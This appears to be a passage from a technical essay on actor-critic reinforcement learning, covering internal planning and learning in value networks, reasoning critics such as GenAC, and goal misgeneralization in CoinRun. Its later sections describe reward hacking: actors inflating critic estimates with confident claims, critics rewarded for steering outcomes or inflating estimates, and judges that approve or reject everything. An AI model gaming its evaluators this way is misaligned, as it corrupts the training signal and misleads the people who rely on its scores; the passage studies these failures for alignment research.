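Training a critic for accuracy favors any internal computation that lowers its error. If the actor plans ahead, the critic may have to do some of the same planning to predict how well the actor will do. If the critic's input includes a record of past rewards, learning from that record while computing the estimate may also lower its error. Researchers have found a learning algorithm inside small value networks and planning inside a game-playing agent. There is less evidence on large critics, and some of it suggests that they don't plan or learn internally.

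### Why prediction might require planning

As in the earlier chess example, a forced mate makes a win nearly certain only if the player sees it. Suppose a program finds such mates by searching many moves ahead. To predict the program's results correctly from every position, a critic has to distinguish positions with a forced mate from similar ones without, which the program needed a search to do.

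Optimal values contain the search in their definition. Without randomness or discounting, two steps of the equation for $V^*$ are

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \max_{a'} \big[ R(s',a') + V^*(s'') \big] \Big]$$

where $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ and $a'$ leads from $s'$ to $s''$. If an episode lasts ten steps with three actions at each, there are 59,049 possible sequences, and the value is the highest total among them. But the equation only defines the right answer, and a network can use any method that gets close to it. Strong players often recognize a lost position at a glance, without working through the moves.

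In a forum discussion of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat top professionals, a participant suggested that a value network is more likely to search internally if it learns to predict games played with tree search. They doubted that AlphaGo's value network searched internally, because the program already had an explicit search and the task seemed too complicated for that kind of network. AlphaGo's value network learned to predict the winners of games that a policy network played against itself without search. Value networks in later Go programs learn from games in which a search chose the moves, so the suggestion applies better to them.

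Another exchange followed Byrnes (2023), *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a post about a brain-inspired AI design. Byrnes thought it unlikely that the world model would contain a hidden planning agent. A reader replied that planning inside the critic would be less far-fetched, because the actor and the critic learn functions defined in terms of each other.

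Training can still favor search inside the critic when the system already has explicit search, because better estimates lower the critic's loss regardless of what the other components do. Explicit search can even strengthen this effect, because it makes the actor's play deeper and so harder to predict from simple cues.

A better reason for doubt is that simple cues may be accurate enough. Suppose an actor always solves half of the puzzles it gets and never solves the other half. A critic that gives every puzzle 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. If a visible feature, such as the number of pieces, correctly indicates which half a puzzle belongs to 80% of the time, a critic that uses it can estimate 0.8 or 0.2 and lower the error to 0.16. Working through each puzzle would lower the error to 0. Training will find that method only if the network has enough capacity for it and partial versions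 already reduce the error. When luck also affects the outcome, no method reaches 0, and planning can reduce the error by less.

### What a network can compute in one pass

An ordinary critic has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, though it can do many computations in parallel at each step. Complexity theory gives a reason to think this limits how well it can estimate values. Shan and colleagues use this argument to justify a critic that reasons in text before estimating a value.

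The argument relies on a result in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023). The paper constructs environments where the rules and the best actions are easy to compute but the optimal values are hard to compute. Each state contains a logic circuit, which is a list of nodes. Each node is either a fixed 0 or 1, or combines earlier nodes with AND, OR or NOT. All the results are unknown at first. An action picks a node and fills in its result if its inputs are already known. The agent gets a reward only if the last node's result is 1.

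A good policy here simply picks any unfinished node whose inputs are known. Finding the value of the starting state is harder. Suppose node 1 is 1, node 2 is 0, node 3 is "node 1 OR node 2" and node 4 is "NOT node 3". Node 3 is then 1 and node 4 is 0, so the agent can never get a reward and the value is 0. In a circuit with a thousand nodes, the result may depend on a chain of hundreds of such steps.

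Feng and Zhong prove that computing this value is *P-complete*. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A P-complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in P, and most computer scientists believe that parallel computation cannot greatly speed up such problems. Networks with fixed depth, reasonable width and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates can solve. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no such network can compute the exact value for circuits of every size. Feng and Zhong show this for simple feedforward networks, and Shan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

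The circuit example involves no planning. Once the simple policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the critic only has to simulate a long chain of steps. The chain's length makes this difficult, so an actor that never plans can still be very hard to predict.

Feng and Zhong's other family of environments does involve search. The agent sees a logical formula with $n$ yes-or-no variables and first decides whether to attempt it. If it declines, it gets 0.5. Otherwise it sets the variables one at a time and gets 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. The starting value is therefore 1 if some setting of the variables makes the formula true and 0.5 otherwise. With 50 variables there are about $10^{15}$ settings. Computing this value is NP-complete, and so is choosing the best first action. All known methods for such problems take impractically long in the worst case.

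These results rest on separations between complexity classes that Feng and Zhong assume rather than prove. They also apply only as problems grow without bound, so a network with enough layers can still handle circuits up to a given size. The environments are built to be hard, and the theorems cover only exact values. If 95% of the circuits in training ended in 1, a critic that always predicted success would have a small average error without evaluating any circuits. The difficulty is also greatest early in an episode, and at the last step the value is just the next reward.

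The result is mixed evidence for internal planning. It supports the idea that accurate prediction can take a lot of computation, but it also implies that a one-pass critic cannot do all of that computation on large problems and has to rely partly on shortcuts.

Feng and Zhong also trained an agent on each of four simulated robot tasks, then fitted feedforward networks of several sizes to the environment's rules and rewards, the agent's policy and the action values. They divided each error by the target's standard deviation to make the errors comparable. In every configuration, the networks fitted the rules and rewards best, the policy less well and the values worst. This order is consistent with the theory, although the values in a robot task may be hard to fit for other reasons.

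Shan and colleagues looked for the effect in language models. They froze an 8-billion-parameter actor and trained one-pass critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on mathematics problems. They compared the critics' estimates with success rates measured over repeated continuations. For each critic size, they tuned the learning rate and the amount of data and trained ten times. The error was about the same at every size, and they attribute this to the limited number of sequential steps. The critics do differ much more in width than in depth, with 28 layers in the smallest and 40 in the largest.

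Their other finding fits this explanation less well. At every size, the final error varied sharply between training runs that differed only in random seed. If expressive power were the only limit, well-trained critics of the same size should end at about the same error. The variation suggests that training often stopped short of what the networks could represent. The PPO critics described earlier also don't look like networks that simulate the solver, since they did no better than chance at telling whether a stretch of a solution had helped.

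### A learning algorithm inside a value network

The clearest case of a process emerging inside a value network involves learning rather than planning. The transformer paper by Wang and colleagues, the source of the semi-gradient formula quoted earlier, studies networks that receive a short history from an unfamiliar environment and must estimate the value of a state there. The weights stay fixed while the network processes the history, so anything it learns about the new environment must come from its internal computation.

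The input is a table with one column for each observed step. Each column holds a list of numbers describing the current state, a similar list for the next state multiplied by a discount factor, and the reward. The last column describes the state to be evaluated and has zeros elsewhere. In each layer, attention updates every column using the others, weighted by how well the columns match. Wang and colleagues mostly used *linear attention*, which leaves out a normalizing step called the softmax and is easier to analyze.

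They first proved that such a network *can* run TD learning. Let $\phi_j$ be the description of the $j$-th state, and suppose the estimated value of a state is $w^\top \phi$, a weighted sum of the numbers in its description. With suitable attention weights, passing through layer $l$ has exactly the same effect as the update

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \big( R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{j+1} - w_l^\top \phi_j \big)\, \phi_j$$

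This is a TD update averaged over all $n$ steps in the history. The vector $w$ exists only implicitly, in the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and is not among the network's trained weights.

The bottom row of the table starts with the observed rewards, followed by a zero. Each layer changes the row so that each reward entry becomes the TD error for its step under the current $w$, and the last entry becomes minus the value estimate for the state being evaluated. The network flips the sign of that last entry and outputs the result.

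In the earlier example, state A leads to B, and leaving B gives a reward of 1. Suppose the history contains each of these steps once, the discount is 1, and each layer changes each state's value estimate by half of its TD error.

| Layers passed | TD error at A | TD error at B | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
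| 3 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The reward takes one layer to reach B and two to reach A. A network with more layers can therefore carry back information from later rewards, and its estimates are closer to the true values.

Wang and colleagues worked out the weights of a 15-layer transformer by hand and tested it on 300 randomly generated tasks, each with 5 to 10 states and its own rules, rewards and policy. The average error fell as the history got longer. The network could not have stored the answers, because it used the same weights for all 300 tasks. But since those weights were not learned, the result shows only what a transformer can do.

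The training experiments used smaller networks. In the main experiment, the network had three layers that shared one set of 162 trainable weights. Each task was a chain of ten states with random transition probabilities, rewards and state descriptions. The network received 320 ordinary TD updates on each of 4,000 tasks, so its only training signal was the TD error of its own estimates. The training did not specify how the network should use the history.

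Across 30 training runs, the average weights were very close to the hand-built ones, apart from an overall scale that affects only the step size. The entries that should be zero stayed near zero, and the others followed the predicted pattern. Networks with two and four layers gave the same result. This entry-by-entry match with a known algorithm is much stronger evidence than similar outputs would be.

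The network could also have learned the residual gradient. Wang and colleagues prove that implementing it requires almost the same attention weights, with two more blocks of nonzero entries. Training left those blocks near zero. One plausible reason is that the simple residual gradient converges to wrong values when transitions are random, as they were in these tasks.

Several variations show how far the result extends:

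- Tasks based on balancing a pole on a cart, with random masses, lengths and gravity, led to the same pattern of weights, with some noise.
- When each layer had its own weights, the first layer was close to the hand-built one and the later layers drifted from it, but the network as a whole still behaved much like TD learning.
- Networks with standard softmax attention also gave estimates close to those of TD learning, though their weights can't be compared with the hand-built ones so directly.
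- A recurrent network, which reads the history one step at a time, did not learn the algorithm. Its errors grew as the history got longer.

TD learning did not emerge when the transition probabilities or the state descriptions were the same in every task. A critic that trains in only one environment can store what it needs in its weights, so learning while it runs helps it less.

The paper's theory covers much less than its experiments. For a single layer, Wang and colleagues define a set of weights that includes ones implementing TD learning. They prove that if the weights are in this set, the average training update keeps them there. The proof requires state descriptions that are symmetric in a certain sense, and it does not show that training ever reaches the set. A single layer is also a trivial case, since TD learning becomes distinctive only from the second layer on. In the first layer,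 $w$ starts at zero, so the terms for later estimates vanish and the update only credits each state with the reward that came right after it.

These networks therefore run a learning process internally, even though they were trained only to make accurate estimates. It is less clear whether they are learned optimizers by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since TD learning follows a rule for reducing errors but does not minimize any fixed loss. Either way, they are a real counterpart of the earlier example of a critic that fits a line to past episodes, because their internal process works only toward accurate estimates.

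### TD errors in a language model

Something similar may happen in much larger networks that learn only to predict text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, play a simple game described in the prompt. The model chose left or right twice per episode, and only the second choice earned points, so it had to learn which first choice led to the better options.

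Over 30 episodes, the larger model often found the best strategy, while a version with 8 billion parameters stayed at about chance. Q-learning explained the larger model's choices better than a rule that considers only immediate rewards, and both explained them far better than a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

The team then looked for TD errors in the model's activations using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into features that are mostly inactive. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors of a Q-learning program fitted to the model's behavior. When the team switched off this feature, the model did significantly worse at the game and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off a feature unrelated to TD errors did not make its choices less like Q-learning.

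In a second task, the model read the moves of a Q-learning program on a five-by-five grid and predicted the next one. Its predictions were better when the prompt showed the true rewards instead of random ones. Four features were important for these predictions, and each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the program's TD errors. This is close to a critic's situation, since the model had to predict a learning system's behavior and partly tracked the quantities the system was computing.

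The evidence is weaker than for Wang and colleagues' networks. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the team picked the best match from many features. Switching these features off showed that they matter, but it did not establish that the model runs the whole TD algorithm. The model was also not a value network, and it may have learned the relevant computations from any of the many kinds of text it trained on.

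### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent is a recurrent network with three layers, and it runs through them three times before each move. It has no separate world model or built-in search. Earlier work found that agents of this type solve more puzzles when they get extra computation before moving. That suggests planning, but a large set of learned rules of thumb could also explain it.

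Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. To look for such sequences, they used *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. They trained one probe to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. They trained another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They used 3,000 episodes for training and 1,000 others for testing.

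The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better from its activations than from the raw board. The main probes had little capacity to work out those moves themselves, since each had only 160 parameters and received the activations for a single square. The network's activations for individual squares therefore already contained information about the agent's future moves.

Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues could watch these paths develop during the agent's computation. In one example, the agent began with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. In others, it extended paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. They compare this to bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

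They then changed the activations that represented the plan, which caused the agent to form and carry out different plans. This step matters most because a network could contain a forecast of its own moves without using it. The plans also emerged at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation.

How much this implies for critics is uncertain. The agent's training rewarded solving Sokoban puzzles, which planning directly helps with. The experiment shows that search can emerge without a designer building it in, but the planning served to solve puzzles rather than to predict value accurately. If editing the plan changes the agent's moves, that shows only that the part of the network that chooses moves relies on the plan.

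A separate test would be needed to show whether the value estimate depends on the plan. One could edit the plan so that it pushes a box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, and check whether the estimated value falls. When the actor and critic share layers, the plan is available to both, and it contains information useful for estimating value. But the critic might still estimate value well enough from the number of boxes that remain.

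### Chess without search

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues asked a similar question about chess. They examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program, with its usual tree search turned off. In positions where the network's output favored a single line of play, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead from its activations with 92% accuracy. Changing the activations on that later move's destination square also disrupted the choice of the current move unusually strongly. Diogo Cruz extended this work in 2025 and found that the network can represent information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far depends heavily on the position. Both studies looked at how the network chooses moves, so critics can raise the same objection to them as to the Sokoban experiments.

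The other study, by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, was about value prediction itself. They used Stockfish, a chess engine that relies on search, to estimate the winning chances of every legal move in positions from 10 million games. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these roughly 15 billion estimates, each in a single pass through the network. By playing the move with the highest predicted winning chance, it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster strength.

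This is close to a direct test of the argument that predicting well leads to planning, because the network learned to predict a planner's results well, though not perfectly. Its high rating could come from looking ahead internally or from having learned an extremely rich set of patterns. In later work, Google DeepMind trained language models to write out a search tree before choosing a move, which makes at least that part of the search visible.

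### Networks built to plan

Designers build planning into some architectures. Value iteration networks, which Aviv Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2016, are the standard example. Such a network takes a map, learns to assign a reward to each square, and repeats a calculation modeled on the equation for $V^*$. In each round, it uses the rewards and the values of neighboring squares to compute a value for each action in each square, then keeps the highest value in each square.

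Suppose the map is a corridor, entering the last square gives a reward of 1, and the discount is 0.9. After one round, the square next to the goal has a value of 1 and the others have 0. After two rounds, the square two steps from the goal has 0.9, and after three, the square three steps away has 0.81. A network that runs ten rounds can't detect a goal eleven steps away. Wang and colleagues' transformers have a similar limit, since each layer carries information about rewards one step further back.

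Other systems, including TreeQN and MCTSNet, leave more of the process to training. MCTSNet is structured as a tree search but learns how to expand the tree, evaluate positions and pass the results back up. MuZero learns a world model and runs an explicit search on it. Bush and colleagues note that agents of the type they studied outperform MuZero at Sokoban, so built-in search is not always better than what an agent learns through training.

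Built-in planning makes it much easier to find out what a network is doing. An engineer can see how many rounds of planning a value iteration network performs and what rewards it assigned to the map. Bush and colleagues had to guess which facts the Sokoban agent's plan might consist of before they could look for them. A probe for the wrong facts would have found nothing, even if the agent had been planning.

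### What this means for large critics

The first of the three claims, that a value network optimizes internally, is true in at least a weak sense of some networks trained only for accuracy. Wang and colleagues' transformers learn while they run, and researchers can tell how from their weights. There is no comparable evidence of planning in a network trained only to estimate value. The chess network trained on Stockfish's estimates is the most likely place to find it.

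The typical critic in language-model training has less opportunity to learn in this way. Its input is a mathematics problem and part of a solution, so TD learning inside the network would have no rewards from earlier attempts to learn from. To predict better, the critic would have to anticipate how the actor will continue, but it can do only a limited number of computational steps in one pass. A critic is much closer to the conditions under which Wang and colleagues saw TD learning emerge if its agent keeps a long record of past attempts and their results across many different tasks.

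## What changes when a critic reasons in text before giving its estimate?

A critic that writes out its reasoning can take many more computational steps than one that answers in a single pass. But text is a series of discrete word choices, and a gradient can't pass through them. Engineers can get around this by training the critic with reinforcement learning, the method they use for actors. The critic is still trained to be accurate, but it now learns by trying out actions and repeating the ones that earn more reward.

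### From prompt to estimate

The most detailed example is GenAC, which Shan and colleagues built for mathematics problems. A scalar critic replaces a language model's word-predicting output layer with one that outputs a number. GenAC's critic keeps the original layer and writes its estimate as text. The actor and critic start from the same 8-billion-parameter model but have separate weights.

GenAC splits each solution into segments at periods and line breaks outside formulas, merging short pieces until each segment has at least 64 tokens. The critic gets a prompt containing the problem, the solution up to a segment boundary, and a description of the actor, for example as an 8-billion-parameter model with an average success rate of 0.29. The training code keeps this rate up to date. The prompt's instructions are to judge the problem's difficulty, infer the actor's ability from the partial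 solution, look for progress and errors, and finish with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the code divides by 10.

The critic's text averages about 300 tokens and can't exceed 1,024, while a solution can run to 8,192. The critic therefore has room to check a few steps, but not to redo a long solution.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-5 responds to the critic's prompt on partial solutions to 12,800 problems, and the critic learns to imitate GPT-5's reasoning. Next, engineers freeze the actor and train the critic for 100 steps by reinforcement learning on the actor's real outcomes. Finally, the actor and critic train together for 200 steps, using eight solutions to each of 128 problems per step.

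### Accuracy as a reward

If $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat v$ is the critic's estimate, the critic's reward is

$$R_v = 1 - (r - \hat v)^2$$

The reward is 0 if the code finds no valid score, so the critic also has to finish in the required format.

Suppose the actor succeeds from some point 29% of the time. A score of 3 earns 0.91 when the actor fails and 0.51 when it succeeds, which averages 0.794. A score of 0 averages only 0.71. As in ordinary regression, the best score is the one closest to the true probability.

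REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, then updates the critic's weights:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \alpha\, R_v\, \nabla_\phi \sum_k \log p_\phi(z_k \mid s, z_{<k})$$

Here $s$ is the prompt and $z_k$ is the $k$-th token of the critic's text. A scalar critic's gradient shows whether the estimate was too high or too low, while REINFORCE only makes the whole text more likely, by an amount that depends on the reward. In the example, a score of 4 earns an average reward of 0.782, which is 0.012 less than a score of 3, but luck changes the reward for a score of 3 by 0.4. The critic therefore needs many samples to learn which score is better. Every token of its text also gets the same credit, including sound reasoning before a bad score, which is the same problem that critics exist to solve for actors.

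A model rewarded for accuracy can still give inaccurate estimates, depending on how the reward is used to update it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the results of gene-perturbation experiments, with a reward that is highest on average for honest probabilities. The model's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.29 on average when it was trained with GRPO, but by at most 0.04 with PPO, RLOO, or GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

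A similar calculation applies to GenAC's reward. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the critic's sampled estimates are all close to it. Raising an estimate slightly increases the reward by 0.4 times the change after a success and reduces it by 1.6 times the change after a failure. Successes are four times as common, so the two effects cancel. But the rewards within a group are four times as spread out after a failure. Dividing by the spread would make the gain and the loss the same size, so the more common successes would push the estimate toward 1. GenAC's pseudocode avoids this by using the critic's reward without normalization.

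### How much the reasoning helps

Shan and colleagues measured the squared gap between each estimate and a success rate over 16 continuations.

| Critic | Error with the actor described | Error without the description |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.129 | 0.164 |

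The untrained model did worse than always answering 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25. GPT-5 is much better at mathematics than the actor, but this did not help it predict when the actor would fail. With a mean squared error of 0.051, estimates are still typically off by about 0.23, though a small part of this comes from noise in the measured success rates.

The trained critic was also better at ranking. It gave the best of eight possible next segments its highest score 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for a scalar critic and 12.5% for chance. Reasoning reduced the error by 20% on the kind of problems both critics had trained on, and by about half on harder competition problems and on science questions.

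The gain for the actor is smaller and less certain. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.90% with GenAC and 50.39% with VC-PPO, a version of PPO that pretrains a scalar critic. Two of the benchmarks account for nearly all of the difference. Two more runs of VC-PPO reached 51.23% and 50.93%, which reduces the average gap to about one point. Shan and colleagues report only one run of GenAC.

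GenAC also takes about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO. Estimating the value at 5 points in a long solution instead of 33 would reduce this to about 1.2 times, according to the paper's compute formula, but the actor would get less detailed credit.

### Do scalar critics stop improving with size?

Shan and colleagues' scalar critics did not improve with size up to 14 billion parameters. Their generative critics improved with size, were more accurate than the scalar critics at every size, and varied much less between random seeds. Neither the description of the actor nor GPT-5's examples alone explains the gap, though either could have given the generative critics an unfair advantage. The 8-billion-parameter generative critic had an error of 0.058 without the description and 0.056 without the examples, compared with 0.067 for the scalar critic.

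Much larger scalar critics have since worked well. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained them alongside actors of up to 397 billion parameters. A 35-billion-parameter actor averaged 80.5 on benchmarks, compared with 76.4 under a modern variant of GRPO, and the largest actor averaged 87.3, compared with 85.1. The largest critic also had a lower and steadier pretraining loss than the 35-billion-parameter one. However, the two critics predicted different actors, and a stronger actor may be easier to predict.

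Shen and colleagues attribute earlier failures partly to training data. Only 5% of the initial 35-billion-parameter actor's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, so a critic trained on them gets very few examples of long, correct solutions. Late in training, 61.8% of such responses were correct. A critic pretrained on responses from both weaker and stronger actors made better predictions early in joint training. Shen and colleagues also found that the newly added output layer, with only 2,048 parameters, produced over 99% of the squared gradient in the first ten updates, so the usual cap on gradient size left very little gradient for the rest of the network. But raising the cap barely changed the final loss, so the evidence for the training-data explanation is stronger.

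Other teams have improved scalar critics by giving them more information. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the critic two graded attempts at the same problem, one success and one failure if both exist. This raised a 4-billion-parameter actor's average accuracy to 50.3%, from 43.5% with PPO, and the method still worked with much smaller critics. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gives the critic the reference answer, which also improved its predictions. In *HiPER* (2026), critics moderately smaller than the actor performed competitively on the household tasks in ALFWorld.

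These results suggest that limited computation wasn't the only problem with the early scalar critics. They don't show that reasoning is unnecessary, because none of these later studies compares a well-trained scalar critic with a reasoning critic at equal compute. Whether any critic is worth using also depends on the task. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) found in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that GRPO needs larger batches to catch up with PPO as tasks get longer and more complex.

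### Can the actor exploit the critic?

Shan and colleagues argue that value estimates resist reward hacking because they act only as baselines. Reward hacking here would mean that the actor learns to get high estimates instead of correct answers.

The pseudocode largely supports their argument. It sets $\lambda = 1$, so each token's advantage is the outcome minus the estimate made before its segment, and the proof that baselines cancel out applies. Suppose the actor has a 0.5 chance of success and writes "this is clearly correct". The true chance stays the same, but the critic's next estimate rises to 0.9. The advantage for that sentence is the outcome minus 0.5, which averages to zero, so training doesn't reinforce the sentence on average. The inflated estimate is used only as the baseline for the next segment, where it also cancels out.

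The pseudocode departs from the proof in a few ways, including PPO's clipping and the normalization of advantages, both described earlier. The normalization has a limited effect here. If every state had a true value of 0.5, even the untrained critic's error of 0.299 would shrink the steps by at most a third. The code also updates the average success rate in the prompt before the critic reads it, so the prompt contains a trace of the outcome the critic is predicting. This trace is tiny because each batch has 1,024 solutions. Liang and colleagues' method avoids this kind of leak by excluding the solution being evaluated from the extra information it gives the critic.

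A later system removes this protection by design. In *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), the actor's own network estimates a value between 0 and 1 in at most four tokens, without written reasoning. It learns these values by next-token prediction instead of reinforcement learning. The actor writes 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens, and each continuation's advantage is the estimate at its end minus the group's average. The actor no longer has to finish the solution, but the estimate now replaces the outcome. If one continuation ends with the boast and gets 0.9 while the other 15 get 0.5, its advantage is +0.375.

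To limit such errors, the system uses these estimates only on problems where the critic's last measured error was below 0.18, and it still finishes the solutions for a quarter of those problems. It scored 20.57% on a set of olympiad proofs, against 18.50% for GRPO, and passed GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text. The error check appears to matter. In a version that finished none of those solutions, the score without the check fell from 13.56% to 13.10% between steps 30 and 40, while a comparable run with the check had reached 15.33% by step 40. This fits an actor learning from the critic's mistakes, but it is one short run and does not show what the actor learned to exploit.

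### What joint training rewards

GenAC's critic learns by trial and error, but its estimate can't change the outcome that determines its reward, because the critic starts reading a solution only after the actor has finished it and the grader has marked it. If its estimates could affect those outcomes, this training could reward the critic for steering them.

The critic's estimate affects later solutions through the actor's update. But the reward for one estimate doesn't include the accuracy of later ones, so REINFORCE doesn't reward the critic for making the actor more predictable. The estimate also influences the actor only weakly, because it is only a baseline.

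This protection depends on when the critic gives its score. In the earlier example, a solver gets one try if the estimate is below 0.5 and up to 20 tries otherwise. If GenAC's critic gave its score before the solver started, a score of 1 would lead to one try and an average reward of 0.910, while a score of 9 would lead to up to 20 tries and an average reward of 0.893. Regression would leave a critic that started high at about 0.88. REINFORCE compares the rewards of the scores it samples, so with enough samples of both, it would move the critic toward a score of 1, and the solver would get only one try.

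Shen and colleagues already use a critic to help choose which problems the actor attempts, favoring those with an estimated success rate near 0.5. Their critic learns by regression, so training does not reward it for influencing that choice. Suppose a critic trained like GenAC's made the choice alone, and the actor attempted each problem with probability $4\hat v(1 - \hat v)$. If a problem's true success rate were 0.1, the actor would attempt it 36% of the time given an accurate estimate, but 96% of the time given an estimate of 0.4. The critic gets no reward for skipped problems, so its average reward would be 0.33 for the accurate estimate and 0.79 for the inflated one. Training would therefore favor the inflated estimate. Each part of this system exists, but nobody appears to have combined them.

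Reinforcement learning therefore matters most for the claim that a critic picks its outputs for their effects. Unlike regression, REINFORCE can credit a critic for steering in its ordinary update, provided the critic's estimates affect the outcomes later used to score them. In GenAC as published, training favors reasoning only for its effect on the critic's own final score. The reward covers only accuracy and a valid format. Written reasoning also gives the critic room to compare possible continuations, which would be a form of search.

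### When evaluators and actors learn together

There is little evidence so far on misbehavior in generative value critics. The closest cases involve language models that judge finished answers. *V1* (2026) trains one model both to write solutions and to score them, and describes two ways this can fail. One is that the model may give every solution a score of 0.5, which is low-risk for the model but doesn't help engineers distinguish good solutions from bad ones. A threshold in the reward prevents this.

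The other failure is closer to steering. If the model practices scoring on pairs of wrong solutions, it may start writing empty ones, because it can easily recognize them as wrong and earn a high reward for accuracy. Wen and colleagues' actor and critic share weights, so the same network produces the outcomes and earns reward for predicting them. In GenAC, the critic's reward changes only the critic's weights, which prevents this failure.

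Judges can also become too lenient or too strict. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model's verdicts on its own answers serve as its reward, so it can increase its reward by approving everything. Without safeguards, it did, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points over 400 steps. *CoVerRL* (2026) describes the opposite failure in a model that learns without reference answers. The model began to reject every solution, and the accuracy of its revised answers fell from about 0.45 to nearly zero. Training on equal numbers of accepted and rejected solutions prevented this.

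Reasoning may make a judge harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), actors trained against judges that didn't reason earned high rewards, but a stronger judge rated their answers poorly. Actors trained against reasoning judges earned high ratings from the stronger judge as well. But that judge is also a language model, so the actors may have learned to exploit both.

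Some text critics are designed for a different purpose. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) replaces the critic's numerical estimate with a written critique of the actor's action. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), the actor revises its answer after reading a critique. One version of the critic's reward is 1 if the revision is better than the original, 0.5 if about equal, and 0 if worse, as decided by a judge that never sees the critique. This reward trains the critic to choose its words for their effect on the actor, as its designers intended.

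No published study appears to test whether a value critic's written reasoning determines its score. The closest is *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), which asked language models to compare summaries while changing only the labels attached to them. False or irrelevant labels shifted both the verdicts and the explanations. The effect was much smaller when the judge had to write down its evidence before scoring and could not edit it afterward. These judges were not trained to estimate value, and GenAC's training on real outcomes may make its critic less sensitive to irrelevant cues. But the critic's reward depends only on its final number, so training does not directly favor reasoning that explains that number.

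## Could a large critic have goals of its own?

A critic can learn to associate reward with the wrong things, and researchers have measured a case of this. Nobody appears to have observed a critic that distorts its estimates to bring about an outcome. Ordinary training works against such distortions wherever outcomes can correct them. However, a system that plans with a critic's estimates can pursue the wrong goals even if the critic has no goals of its own.

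### The critic that valued a wall

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The only reward is 10 for collecting the coin, which ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent in an unfamiliar setting keeps its abilities but appears to pursue something other than the reward.

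One experiment compared the critic's estimates with and without a visible coin, using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A map of which pixels most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

The wall and the coin always appeared together in training, so a critic that relied on the wall was as accurate as one that relied on the coin. Relying on the coin instead would not have lowered the loss.

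The actor had learned something different from the critic. When the team made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran through every time. If those episodes were independent, the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall and fell after it passed through. An actor that sought the highest estimate would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor's proxy for the coin was moving right, while the critic's was the wall.

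PPO allows this split because the actor doesn't use the critic to choose its moves. The critic's estimates affect the actor only through training. In the training levels, moving right always led to the wall, so the two proxies never conflicted. If engineers had used the critic to choose moves, as in the household agent described earlier, the agent would probably have stopped at the wall.

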